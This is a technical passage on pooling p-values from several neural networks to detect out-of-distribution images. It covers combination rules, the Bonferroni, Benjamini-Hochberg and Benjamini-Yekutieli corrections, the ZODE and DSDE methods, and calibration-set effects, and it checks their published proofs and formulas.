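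For seven networks, a mean of at most 0.05 means a sum of at most 0.35. Only the $k=0$ term applies, and the probability is

$$\frac{0.35^7}{7!} = \frac{0.000643}{5040} \approx 1.3\times 10^{-7}.$$

A detector with this threshold would flag about one ID input in eight million instead of one in twenty. It would also miss nearly every OOD input, because all seven networks would have to give very low p-values. The Irwin–Hall probability reaches 0.05 at a sum of 2.24, so the right threshold for the mean is 2.24/7 = 0.32.

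That threshold relies on independence, and networks trained on the same data are not independent. If the seven networks were exact copies, the mean would equal each single p-value and the correct threshold would be 0.05. With other kinds of dependence, even 0.05 can be too high. Suppose there are two networks, and the second p-value is $0.1 - p_1$ when the first p-value $p_1$ is at most 0.1, and equal to $p_1$ otherwise. Both p-values are uniform, but their mean is at most 0.05 for 10% of ID inputs.

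Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, showed that doubling the arithmetic mean of several p-values gives a valid p-value, however the originals depend on each other. A detector that may flag at most 5% of ID inputs should therefore compare the mean with 0.025.

The rule has counterparts for other kinds of average. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency* puts them in one family: *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) writes the averages as

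$$M_r = \Big(\frac{p_1^r+\dots+p_m^r}{m}\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $r=1$ gives the arithmetic mean, $r=0$ (as a limit) the geometric mean on which Fisher's method is based, $r=-1$ the harmonic mean, and $r=-\infty$ the minimum. The lower $r$ is, the more the smallest p-value counts. The multiplier that makes the result valid under any dependence is 2 for the arithmetic mean, $e$ for the geometric mean, $e\ln m$ for the harmonic mean of three or more p-values, and $m$ for the minimum (the Bonferroni method). For the two inputs above, the combined p-values become:

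| Average | Multiplier for seven networks | One at 0.0001, six at 0.5 | All seven at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Geometric | 2.72 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Harmonic | 5.29 | 0.004 | 1 |
| Minimum | 7 | 0.0007 | 1 |

None of the rules can now flag the input with seven p-values of 0.2. This is reasonable, since seven copies of one network would also give seven identical p-values, which are no more evidence than a single p-value of 0.2. The extreme p-value still affects the harmonic mean and the minimum.

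Stronger assumptions or randomness can recover some of the lost power. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), if the order of the p-values carries no information, one may double the smallest of the running averages ($p_1$, then the mean of $p_1$ and $p_2$, and so on) instead of the final one. Networks that differ only in a randomly drawn seed plausibly meet this condition, but a mixed model zoo does not. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes a test that draws its threshold at random, for example between 0 and 0.1 when the level is 5%. The drawn threshold exceeds 0.025 three times out of four, but the test may accept an image on one run and flag the same image on the next.

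### Allowing for correlation

A simpler way to handle dependence is to treat the pooled number as a new score and pick the threshold that accepts 95% of a set of ID images, just as for a single network. This threshold accounts for the networks' correlations on ID images. Haroush and colleagues do this for Fisher's sum and recommend using a separate set of images that the network did not see in training.

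Dadalto and colleagues instead correct the theoretical distribution. For Fisher's method they use Brown's correction, which replaces the usual chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one, $c\,\chi^2_{k'}$, where

$$c = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]}, \qquad k' = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[F]^2}{\operatorname{Var}(F)} .$$

Correlation leaves the mean of $F$ at $2m$ but raises its variance. For seven independent p-values, $F$ has a variance of 28, which gives $c=1$ and $k'=14$, the ordinary distribution. For seven identical p-values, the variance is 196, which gives $c=7$ and $k'=2$. These values are exact because $F$ is then seven times the statistic for one p-value.

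For Stouffer's method, they use Hartung's correction. With equal weights and a common correlation $\rho$ between the normal scores, the correction divides the sum of the scores by $\sqrt{m(1-\rho)+m^2\rho}$ instead of $\sqrt m$. The seven p-values of 0.2 combine to 0.013 under independence but to 0.15 with $\rho = 0.6$, so the input is no longer suspicious.

Both corrections with a fixed $\rho$ change only the threshold. They keep the order of the inputs, so AUROC stays the same. FPR95 also stays the same when its threshold comes from ID data.

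Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, built the covariance of the normal scores into their test. With CIFAR-10 as ID, average AUROC fell from 96.77% to 93.11%. They had estimated the covariance on ID data and assumed it was the same for OOD inputs, which they could not check. Haroush and colleagues grouped weakly correlated p-values before pooling, which improved results only marginally.

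### Which rule detects more?

Most tests of these rules pool several scores or layers from one network, so they are better evidence about the rules than about model zoos. Haroush and colleagues pooled the p-values of a network's internal channels, each of which produces a map of responses to one visual pattern. Their detector, MaSF, works in four steps:

1. It takes the maximum of each channel's map and computes a p-value from ID images of the predicted class. The p-value is two-sided, since unusually high and unusually low responses are both suspicious.
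2. Within each layer, it sorts the channels' p-values and takes the smallest value of $m\,p_{(j)}/j$, where $p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest. This is Simes's rule, which rests on the same comparison as the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule.
3. It pools the layers with Fisher's method.
4. It converts the result into a final p-value using ID data.

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on a DenseNet and a ResNet-34, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn, with three OOD sets for each. They count OOD as positive, so the figures here are their main measure converted to FPR95. MaSF averaged 3.6%, against 5.1% for GRAM and 53.3% for MSP. It averaged 35.3% when it used only the best of the late layers they tried, so pooling across layers made a large difference.

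The choice of rule mattered less. Using Fisher's method for both channels and layers gave 4.7%, as did using Simes's rule for both. Using Fisher's method for channels and Simes's rule for layers, the reverse of MaSF, gave 9.9%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that signs of an OOD input appear in many layers but perhaps in only a few channels of each, or that the channels are too correlated for Fisher's method. Correlation seems the more likely reason, because MaSF still achieved 4.8% with a random tenth of the channels, which would often miss the signs if they appeared in only a few channels.

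Dadalto and colleagues compared the rules on ImageNet, pooling 14 scores from a single ResNet-50 and testing on eight OOD sets. The table gives AUROC in percent, with NINCO as the near-OOD example and Textures as the far-OOD example. MaxCos, which uses cosine similarity, had the best average of the 14 scores.

| Method | Eight sets | NINCO | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 89.8 | 84.3 | 96.4 |
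| Stouffer | 89.6 | 84.6 | 95.5 |
| Mean p-value | 89.3 | 84.6 | 94.4 |
| Minimum | 88.5 | 80.9 | 97.2 |
| MaxCos alone | 88.4 | 82.7 | 98.4 |

The minimum was the best of the four rules on Textures and clearly the worst on NINCO, which fits the calculations above. On Textures, three scores had an AUROC above 97% while others were mediocre, so it helped to use only the score that most strongly indicated an out-of-distribution input. On NINCO, no score had an AUROC above 82.7%, and the rules that add up weak evidence did better.

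Converting the scores to p-values contributed little by itself. Averaging the p-values and averaging the standardized scores both gave 89.3%, and scaling each score by its minimum and maximum gave 89.1%. Fisher's method did half a point better than the mean p-value, so its gain came from the way it weights low p-values.

Reehorst and Schniter found that the minimum did worse by a larger margin. They pooled 24 scores from ResNet-18s, most of them computed on rotated copies of each image. With CIFAR-10 as ID and four other datasets as OOD, average FPR95 was 13.7% for Stouffer, 13.8% for Fisher and 20.8% for the minimum. Their own rule, a generalized likelihood ratio test, also had 13.8%. It adds up the squares of the clearly negative normal scores and gives little weight to the rest, so a confidently wrong score can cancel little of the evidence. On a harder task, with one CIFAR-10 class as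 OOD and the other nine as ID, their rule had the highest average AUROC (82.39%), and the other three had between 81.47% and 81.77%.

### Pooling against the best single score

In the ImageNet comparison, Fisher's method averaged 1.4 points higher across the eight test sets than the best single score. It beat the best single score on only four of those sets. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, for example, it reached 75.8%, while a refined Mahalanobis score reached 78.2%.

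When a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16) replaced the ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score beat pooling even on average, with an AUROC of 96.8% against 96.1% for Fisher's method. But the Mahalanobis score was the worst of all on the ResNet-50, at 69.6%. An engineer who chose it for its results on one network could do very badly on another, while Fisher's method came close to the best score or exceeded it on both.

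*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) describes a more favorable case for pooling, with two nearly uncorrelated statistics. Both are computed from generative models, which assign a likelihood to each image. Typicality measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the ID average, and the score statistic measures how strongly the log-likelihood would change if the model's parameters changed. On ID images of clothing, the correlation between the two was −0.014 for one of the models, and Fisher's sum followed the chi-squared distribution expected for independent p-values.

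For a model trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits, typicality had an AUROC of 83.14% and the score statistic had 88.22%. Combining their p-values with Fisher's method gave 93.69%. Fisher's method beat the better of the two statistics in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The gains were small when CIFAR-10 was in-distribution and CIFAR-100 was out-of-distribution, where the AUROC of Fisher's method never exceeded 59%.

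Pooling hurt detection most when one statistic was useless. For another clothing model, typicality was slightly worse than chance (48.07%), while the score statistic reached 91.14%. Combining them with Fisher's method gave 85.98%. The harmonic mean did better (88.53%) because it depends more on the smaller p-value, but it was still worse than the score statistic alone.

Reehorst and Schniter saw the same effect with more scores. On the task with one CIFAR-10 class as OOD, their rule's average AUROC fell from 84.52% with four strong scores to 82.39% after they added twenty others, most of them much weaker.

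A weak score can still be worth including if its errors differ from those of the other scores. Dadalto and colleagues tried every subset of their 14 scores on the ResNet-50, and the best four together reached an average AUROC of 91.4%, higher than all 14 together. One of the four was GradNorm, which was the second-worst score on its own, at 82.6%. They needed labeled OOD images to find this subset, and the best subset for an easy test set differed from the best one for a hard test set.

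## How does multiple testing turn many p-values into one decision?

The simplest way to use several detectors is to flag an input as OOD if any one of them does. This rule loses too many ID inputs. If each of seven detectors accepts 95% of ID inputs and their mistakes are independent, an ID input passes all seven with probability $0.95^7 = 0.698$, so the combined TPR is only 69.8%. In general, $m$ independent detectors that each reject a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs together reject a share of

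$$1-(1-\alpha)^m,$$

which approaches 100% as the zoo grows.

With their seven CIFAR-10 networks, Xue and colleagues measured a TPR of 69.89% for this rule, almost exactly what independent detectors would give. *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2024), the later version of that paper, reports 85.76% with six ImageNet networks. This is well above the 73.5% expected from independent detectors, presumably because the networks often reject the same images. The rule still wrongly flags about one ID image in seven.

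Stricter thresholds restore the TPR. If each of seven independent detectors accepts 99.27% of ID inputs, all seven together accept 95%. Each model then flags an input only if its p-value is below 0.0073. Xue and colleagues note that such conservative detectors catch only extreme OOD inputs. The rule also doesn't use agreement between models, so an input with a p-value of 0.01 on all seven would be accepted as ID.

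### Thresholds for sorted p-values

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with this accumulation of errors. Three of its standard corrections sort the p-values from lowest to highest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and compare them with adjusted thresholds:

| Correction | Flags the input if |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | $p_{(1)} \le \alpha/m$ |
| Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) | $p_{(j)} \le j\alpha/m$ for at least one $j$ |
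| Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) | $p_{(j)} \le j\alpha/(m h_m)$ for at least one $j$, where $h_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ |

The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With seven models and $\alpha = 0.05$, each model has a 0.71% chance of wrongly flagging an ID input, so the chance that at least one does is at most 5%, however the models depend on each other. But the rule uses only the lowest p-value, so it also ignores agreement among the models.

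The BH rule from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) accounts for how many models agree. The comparison $p_{(j)} \le j\alpha/m$ holds exactly when at least $j$ models have p-values of $j\alpha/m$ or lower. With seven models and $\alpha = 0.05$, BH flags an input if at least one model has a p-value of at most 0.0071, at least two have p-values of at most 0.0143, at least three have p-values of at most 0.0214, and so on, up to all seven at 0.05 or lower.

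These extra comparisons don't push the share of wrongly flagged ID inputs above 5% if the models are independent. With two such models, Bonferroni flags an input if either p-value is at most 0.025, which happens for $1 - 0.975^2 = 4.94\%$ of ID inputs. BH also flags it if both p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05, which adds $0.025^2 = 0.06\%$ and brings the total to exactly 5%. Two moderately low p-values are rare for ID inputs but may be common for OOD inputs, so BH can detect many more OOD inputs while wrongly flagging only slightly more ID inputs.

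The BY correction divides every BH threshold by $h_m$, which is 2.59 for seven models, so the 5% limit holds however the p-values depend on each other. The first BY threshold is 0.0028, far below Bonferroni's 0.0071, and the BY thresholds exceed Bonferroni's only from the third-smallest p-value on (0.0083). BY can therefore catch an input that Bonferroni misses only if at least three models have low p-values.

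Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a BY-type rule to combine up to eleven scores from one network. They also divided the thresholds by $1+\epsilon$ to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. Like Haroush and colleagues, they added one to both counts when estimating a p-value, so the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration inputs is $1/(n+1)$. In a zoo of seven models with such p-values, a single model can trigger Bonferroni or BH only if $n$ is at least 139. For BY, $n$ must be at least 362, even without the division by $1+\epsilon$.

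### The ZODE algorithm

ZODE applies the BH rule to a model zoo, with the same kind of score on every network. Before deployment, the engineer computes the scores of all calibration inputs on all $m$ networks. For each test input, the detector then takes these steps:

1. It computes the input's score on each network, for example the KNN score.
2. It converts each score into a p-value, using the same network's calibration scores.
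3. It sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest.
4. It compares the $j$-th lowest with $j\alpha/m$, for every $j$ from 1 to $m$.
5. If no comparison succeeds, it accepts the input as ID.
6. If any comparison succeeds, it flags the input as OOD. It also finds the largest $j$ that succeeds, called $k$, and reports the $k$ networks with the lowest p-values as responsible.

Xue and colleagues call this "sample-aware model selection", because the list of responsible networks changes from input to input. They used the list to search for OOD images that only one network catches ($k = 1$). They show five such images from Textures, each caught by a different ImageNet network, and the 2022 version shows seven from Places365, one for each CIFAR-10 network. These images are direct evidence that the networks miss different inputs, although saying that "only one" network catches each image is slightly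 too strong. If the two lowest of seven p-values are 0.001 and 0.02 and the rest are high, ZODE reports only the network with the lowest p-value, but the network with the second lowest would also have flagged the image on its own at the 5% level.

The main limitation that Xue and colleagues name is storage, since ZODE keeps every calibration score while an ordinary detector keeps only one threshold. If $\alpha$ is fixed, this is easy to avoid, because the decision depends only on which of the values $j\alpha/m$ each p-value falls below. A zoo of seven networks then needs only seven score thresholds per network, or 49 numbers in total.

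### An example with seven p-values

Suppose seven networks give an input the p-values 0.009, 0.013, 0.12, 0.25, 0.41, 0.60 and 0.83, and $\alpha = 0.05$.

| $j$ | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | BH threshold | BY threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0028 |
| 2 | 0.013 | – | 0.0143 | 0.0055 |
| 3 | 0.12 | – | 0.0214 | 0.0083 |
| 4 | 0.25 | – | 0.0286 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.41 | – | 0.0357 | 0.0138 |
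| 6 | 0.60 | – | 0.0429 | 0.0165 |
| 7 | 0.83 | – | 0.0500 | 0.0193 |

Bonferroni accepts the input because the smallest p-value, 0.009, is above 0.0071. BH also fails this comparison, but it flags the input because the next p-value, 0.013, is below its threshold of 0.0143. No later comparison succeeds, so $k = 2$ and ZODE reports the networks with p-values 0.009 and 0.013, even though the first network's own comparison failed. BY accepts the input because none of the p-values comes close to falling below its BY threshold.

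Each rule also has a combined p-value, the lowest $\alpha$ at which it would flag the input. For BH this is the smallest value of $m\,p_{(j)}/j$ over all $j$, which Haroush and colleagues compute within each layer in MaSF. The table also lists Fisher's method and the mean, with their distributions for independent p-values.

| Rule | Combined p-value | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.063 | Accept |
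| BH | 0.0455 | Flag |
| BY | 0.118 | Accept |
| Fisher | 0.013 | Flag |
| Mean p-value (0.32) | 0.049 | Flag, barely |

Fisher's method rejects the input most strongly because it also counts the values of 0.12 and 0.25 as mild evidence. The mean lies almost exactly on its threshold. The two rules that accept the input are the two that are valid under any dependence, so whether the input should count as suspicious depends largely on how correlated the networks are.

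### What the 5% refers to

The rule for flagging an input predates the BH procedure. Simes proposed it in 1986 as a test of the overall hypothesis that all $m$ null hypotheses are true. The test rejects this hypothesis if $p_{(j)} \le j\alpha/m$ for at least one $j$. In ZODE the overall hypothesis is that the input is ID, so $\alpha$ limits the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and $1-\alpha$ is the target TPR.

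Benjamini and Hochberg instead aimed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the rejected hypotheses. In one of their examples, a trial compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At the 5% level, Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 left three significant differences. BH added a fourth, a reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 was below BH's fourth threshold of 0.0133. The treatments in such a trial may differ in some outcomes and not in others, but for an ID input all $m$ null hypotheses are true, so every rejection is a mistake. The false discovery rate then equals the probability of rejecting at least one hypothesis, so a procedure that controls it can also control the TPR.

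Applying BH across models doesn't control the share of ID inputs among the flagged ones. Suppose a detector with a TPR of 95% receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, so even if it catches every OOD input, 83% of the inputs it flags are ID. An engineer who wants to limit this share has to apply BH across inputs instead, as Bergamin and colleagues do with the Fisher p-values of a whole set of images.

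The list of responsible models is less well supported than the decision itself. Simes's test covers only the overall hypothesis, and Hommel (1988) showed in *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test* that the same comparisons can wrongly reject individual hypotheses more often than $\alpha$. Suppose an OOD input has p-values near zero on three models but looks normal on the other four. ZODE adds one of those four to the list if its p-value is at most 0.0286, the fourth threshold. If those four p-values are independent, the chance of listing at least one of the four models by mistake is about 11%.

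### The DSDE algorithm

The false discovery rate in this last case is nevertheless well under 5%. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if $m_0$ of $m$ null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, the rate is at most $m_0\alpha/m$, here four sevenths of 5%, or 2.9%. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSDE*, put the unused part of the allowance to work. They estimate the share $\pi_0$ of models to which the input looks normal and divide the BH thresholds by it:

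$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j\alpha}{m\,\hat\pi_0}.$$

If the input looks normal to half of the models, for example, all thresholds double.

The estimate comes from a method by Storey. Models to which the input looks normal have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the others have mostly low ones. Above a suitable tuning point $\lambda$, nearly all p-values therefore belong to the normal group, and they should make up a share of about $\pi_0(1-\lambda)$ of the total. This gives

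$$\hat\pi_0(\lambda) = \frac{\text{number of p-values above } \lambda}{m(1-\lambda)}.$$

In the example above, two of the seven p-values exceed 0.5, so $\lambda = 0.5$ gives an estimate of $2/3.5 = 0.57$, or four models out of seven.

The choice of $\lambda$ is a compromise. If it is too low, some p-values above it come from models that did respond to the input, which biases the estimate. If it is too high, so few p-values remain above it that the estimate becomes erratic. DSDE uses a solution from Kostic and Fryzlewicz (2023), in *A Change-Point Approach to Estimating the Proportion of False Null Hypotheses*. Plotted against their ranks, the sorted p-values of an OOD input typically start with a flat stretch near zero and then rise along a fairly straight line. The best $\lambda$ is near the bend. To find it, the method compares the slope between ranks $i$ and $2i$ with the slope between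 zero and rank $i$:

$$d(i) = \frac{p_{(2i)} - p_{(i)}}{i} - \frac{p_{(i)}}{i} = \frac{p_{(2i)} - 2p_{(i)}}{i}.$$

The rank with the largest difference marks the bend, and its p-value becomes $\lambda$.

With seven models, the settings that Geng and colleagues chose leave only the second and third p-values as candidates for $\lambda$. In the example, $d(2) = (0.25 - 0.026)/2 = 0.112$ and $d(3) = (0.60 - 0.24)/3 = 0.120$, so $\lambda$ is the third p-value, 0.12. Four p-values are higher, which gives $\hat\pi_0 = 4/(7 \times 0.88) = 0.65$. The first three thresholds rise from 0.0071, 0.0143 and 0.0214 to 0.011, 0.022 and 0.033, and the two smallest p-values fall below theirs. BH also flags this input, but if the second p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.013, only DSDE would flag it.

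The formula printed in *DSDE* multiplies by $1-\lambda$, but Kostic and Fryzlewicz divide by it. Multiplying would keep $\hat\pi_0$ at or below 5/7. All thresholds would then be at least 1.4 times as high as BH's, and seven independent networks would wrongly flag at least 7% of ID inputs. Geng and colleagues report a TPR of 94.91% on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they divided in their experiments and that the formula is a misprint.

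### What DSDE gives up

BH leaves part of its 5% allowance unused only for OOD inputs. An ID input produces abnormal scores only by chance, so its true $\pi_0$ is 1 and BH already uses the full 5%. If the estimate for an ID input falls below 1, DSDE loosens the thresholds even though it should accept the input.

The effect is easiest to calculate for Storey's estimate with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5. With seven independent models, this rule wrongly flags 7.7% of ID inputs. For one ID input in 128, all seven p-values fall below 0.5 by chance, so the estimate is zero and the rule flags the input even if none of them is small. Adding one to the number of p-values above $\lambda$ would lower the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged to just under 5%, but DSDE does not do this. Its choice of $\lambda$ makes the errors less severe, because with seven models $\hat\pi_0$ cannot fall below 4/7 and the thresholds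 can grow by at most 75%.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may lower the TPR, and they prove no bound on the loss. They rely on experiments, in which they chose the settings of the change-point search to bring the TPR close to 95%. They used a different setting for a larger zoo, so an engineer with another set of networks should measure the TPR again on held-out ID data.

The theory behind the change-point method doesn't cover a case as small as DSDE, which has only seven p-values. Kostic and Fryzlewicz prove what happens as the number of independent p-values grows without limit, and their smallest simulations use 50. In one of these, five of the 50 null hypotheses were false, and the estimate of that number had a root-mean-square error of 2.9. That is much better than the 5.7 for $\lambda = 0.5$, but still more than half the true number. Kostic and Fryzlewicz also call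 the method unsuitable when a large share of the null hypotheses is false, because the bend can lie no further than halfway along the ranks. This does little harm in DSDE, because BH flags an OOD input anyway if it has very low p-values on most models.

*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (2024), which tests p-values from the layers of a single network, describes a more cautious adaptive rule. It runs plain BH first and accepts the input if BH flags no layer. If BH flags any layer, the rule estimates how many layers look normal and loosens the thresholds. The looser thresholds can flag more layers but can't change the decision about the input, so the rule has the same TPR as plain BH and catches the same number of OOD inputs.

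## When does the promised true positive rate hold?

ZODE aims for a TPR of $1-\alpha$. In Theorem 1, Xue and colleagues state that ZODE accepts an ID input with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ if $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 and the models' scores for that input are independent of each other. The theorem is true, but the published proof is wrong.

### Repairing the proof

The proof starts from the joint density of the sorted p-values. For $m$ independent uniform p-values this density is $m!$, but only where the values are in ascending order. Everywhere else it is zero. In their supplement, Xue and colleagues integrate $m!$ over all values with $x_j \ge j\alpha/m$, in any order, and obtain

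$$m!\prod_{j=1}^m\Big(1-\frac{j\alpha}{m}\Big)$$

as the probability of accepting an ID input. For two models and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is $2 \times 0.975 \times 0.95 = 1.85$, which cannot be a probability. For seven models it is about 4,111. The rest of the proof shows by induction that the expression is at least $1-\alpha$, which is true but useless.

For two models, the calculation given earlier for $\alpha = 0.05$ works at any level. Both p-values exceed $\alpha/2$ with probability $(1-\alpha/2)^2$, but ZODE still flags the input if neither exceeds $\alpha$, so the TPR is

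$$\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)^2-\Big(\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)^2 = 1-\alpha .$$

Larger zoos follow by induction. Let $t$ be the largest of $m$ p-values, which must exceed $\alpha$ for ZODE to accept the input. Given $t$, the other $m-1$ p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and $t$. Dividing them by $t$ makes them uniform between 0 and 1, and their conditions become the BH conditions for $m-1$ models at the level $(m-1)\alpha/(mt)$. If the result holds for $m-1$ models, they meet these conditions with probability $1-(m-1)\alpha/(mt)$. The density of $t$ is $mt^{m-1}$, so the probability of accepting the input is

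$$\int_\alpha^1 m t^{m-1}\Big(1-\frac{(m-1)\alpha}{mt}\Big)dt = (1-\alpha^m)-\alpha(1-\alpha^{m-1}) = 1-\alpha .$$

Simes (1986) proved this equality in *An improved Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*. The result is slightly stronger than Theorem 1 because the TPR is exactly $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$ need not be below 0.5.

### Networks that are not independent

The assumption of independence is harder to defend than the conclusion drawn from it. Xue and colleagues argue that it holds when the models learn distinct features. But even then, the same image, such as a very dark photograph of a dog, could score low on all of them. Xue and colleagues accept that p-values may be correlated in practice, and they rely on measured TPRs to show that ZODE still works.

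*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proved that BH remains valid under positive regression dependency. Roughly, this means that a higher p-value on one network never makes high p-values on the others less likely. Jointly normal scores satisfy the condition if none of their correlations is negative. Seven copies of one network also satisfy it. Their p-values are all equal, so BH flags an input exactly when the common p-value is at most 0.05, and the TPR is still 95%.

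Difficult images probably make the scores in a zoo positively correlated, but positive regression dependency is a stronger condition, and Xue and colleagues do not test it. Without it, BH can flag more than a fraction $\alpha$ of ID inputs. Suppose there are two networks and $\alpha = 0.05$. For 2.5% of ID inputs, only the first network has a p-value below 0.025. For another 2.5%, only the second does, and for another 2.5%, both p-values lie between 0.025 and 0.05. Each network's p-values can still be uniform, but BH flags 7.5% of ID inputs.

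With seven models, BH's TPR cannot fall below 87.0%, whatever the dependence between them. This is because BY is valid under any dependence, and BH at level $\alpha$ has the same thresholds as BY at level $\alpha h_m$, which here is $0.05 \times 2.59 = 13.0\%$. An engineer who needs a guaranteed 95% can use BY itself, but it detects fewer OOD inputs. With independent networks, BY flags only 1.9% of ID inputs, well below the 5% allowed.

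### P-values from a finite calibration set

All these results assume exact p-values, but a detector has to estimate them from $n$ calibration inputs. One estimate, called the conformal p-value, is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $k$ is the number of calibration scores at or below the input's score.

If the test input is ID, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores (the calibration scores and its own). The conformal p-value is therefore equally likely to be $1/(n+1)$, $2/(n+1)$ and so on up to 1, so the probability that it is at most $t$ is no more than $t$. This argument needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

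Xue and colleagues don't add one to the numerator and denominator of their p-values, so the p-values can be zero. This hardly matters with thousands of calibration inputs, but it does with 100. With 100 calibration inputs and seven independent networks, 6.7% of ID inputs would get at least one p-value of zero, and BH flags every such input as OOD.

Even with the added 1s, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes how the false alarm rate varies from one calibration set to another. For a continuous score and a threshold $t$ on the p-value, the share of ID inputs the detector wrongly flags follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)t$ rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a threshold of 0.05,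 this share has a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points.

Multiple testing needs a larger calibration set than a single detector because its thresholds lie further out in the tail. These are the figures for one network at BH's first threshold for seven models, 0.0071:

| Calibration inputs | Mean share of ID inputs wrongly flagged | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 0.71% | 0.71 points |
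| 1,000 | 0.70% | 0.26 points |
| 10,000 | 0.71% | 0.08 points |

A single network can trigger BH only if the calibration set has at least 139 inputs. With exactly 139, about one calibration set in seven leads to more than twice the intended share of false alarms at the threshold that network must pass. A reliable rate requires thousands of inputs.

Bates and colleagues also propose adjusted p-values that are valid, with a chosen probability, for the particular calibration set in use. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a probability of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, becomes 0.0046. This makes detection harder. By their formula, with seven models, a network's p-value could meet BH's first threshold only if at most one of the 1,000 calibration scores were as low as the input's, compared with up to six without the adjustment.

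### Several networks sharing one calibration set

Sharing a calibration set also makes the p-values dependent. If the set contains unusually high scores, the p-values of all later inputs are too low. Bates and colleagues analyzed this for many test inputs scored by one detector. The p-values of any two ID inputs have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$, which is tiny but adds up over many inputs. For example, suppose Fisher's method tests at the 5% level whether a large batch contains any OOD input, and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. If all the inputs are ID, the test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

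BH does not have this problem. Bates and colleagues proved that the conformal p-values of different inputs are positively regression dependent, so BH across inputs controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. BH with Storey's correction does too, provided that the estimate of the proportion of true nulls includes the +1 that DSDE omits.

ZODE, by contrast, combines several p-values for the same input. Magesh and colleagues point out that the result of Bates and colleagues does not apply, because these p-values depend on each other through the input as well as through the calibration set. They conclude that positive regression dependency does not hold. This conclusion is too strong, since the property does hold when the networks are identical, but it is not guaranteed in general.

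Magesh and colleagues' own method avoids the question by dividing the BY thresholds by $1+\epsilon$. The proof considers how often, for a given calibration set, an ID input's p-value for each score falls below each threshold. If none of these rates is more than $1+\epsilon$ times its intended value, the argument behind BY limits the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged to $\alpha$. Magesh and colleagues derive how large the calibration set must be for all the rates to stay within this limit with probability $1-\delta$.

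For seven models, $\alpha = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the condition requires about 9,400 calibration inputs. With that many, the engineer can be 90% sure that the TPR is at least 95% for the calibration set actually in use, regardless of how the models depend on each other. But the rule is very conservative. If the models were independent, it would flag only about 1% of ID inputs. A smaller $\epsilon$ would raise the thresholds but require more calibration inputs.

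The share of wrongly flagged ID inputs stayed below the theoretical limit in experiments with a ResNet and a DenseNet, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. It came surprisingly close for the ResNet on SVHN, given such cautious thresholds, possibly because Magesh and colleagues took the calibration images from the training data. Networks often produce higher scores on images they were trained on, so new ID images would get p-values that are too low.

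### The reported rates look like independence

The published TPRs make it possible to check how dependent the networks in a zoo are. Geng and colleagues report TPRs for several rules with the same seven CIFAR-10 networks. The table compares them with the values that follow from independent networks and from seven identical ones, in percent:

| Rule | Reported TPR | Independent networks | Identical networks |
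|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any network does | 69.87 | 69.83 | 95.00 |
| Bonferroni | 95.07 | 95.11 | 99.29 |
| BH | 94.96 | 95.00 | 95.00 |
| BY | 98.11 | 98.07 | 98.07 |
| Majority vote | 99.98 | 99.98 | 95.00 |

We can learn little from BH and BY because both extremes give them the same TPR. For the other three rules, the TPRs are within 0.04 points of the values expected under independence. Chance alone could cause differences of a few tenths of a point on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the figures are about as close to exact independence as they could be.

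This is surprising for networks trained on the same images. If the scores were normally distributed, the any-network rule would have a TPR of 71.6% with a correlation of 0.1 between networks, and 79.7% with a correlation of 0.5.

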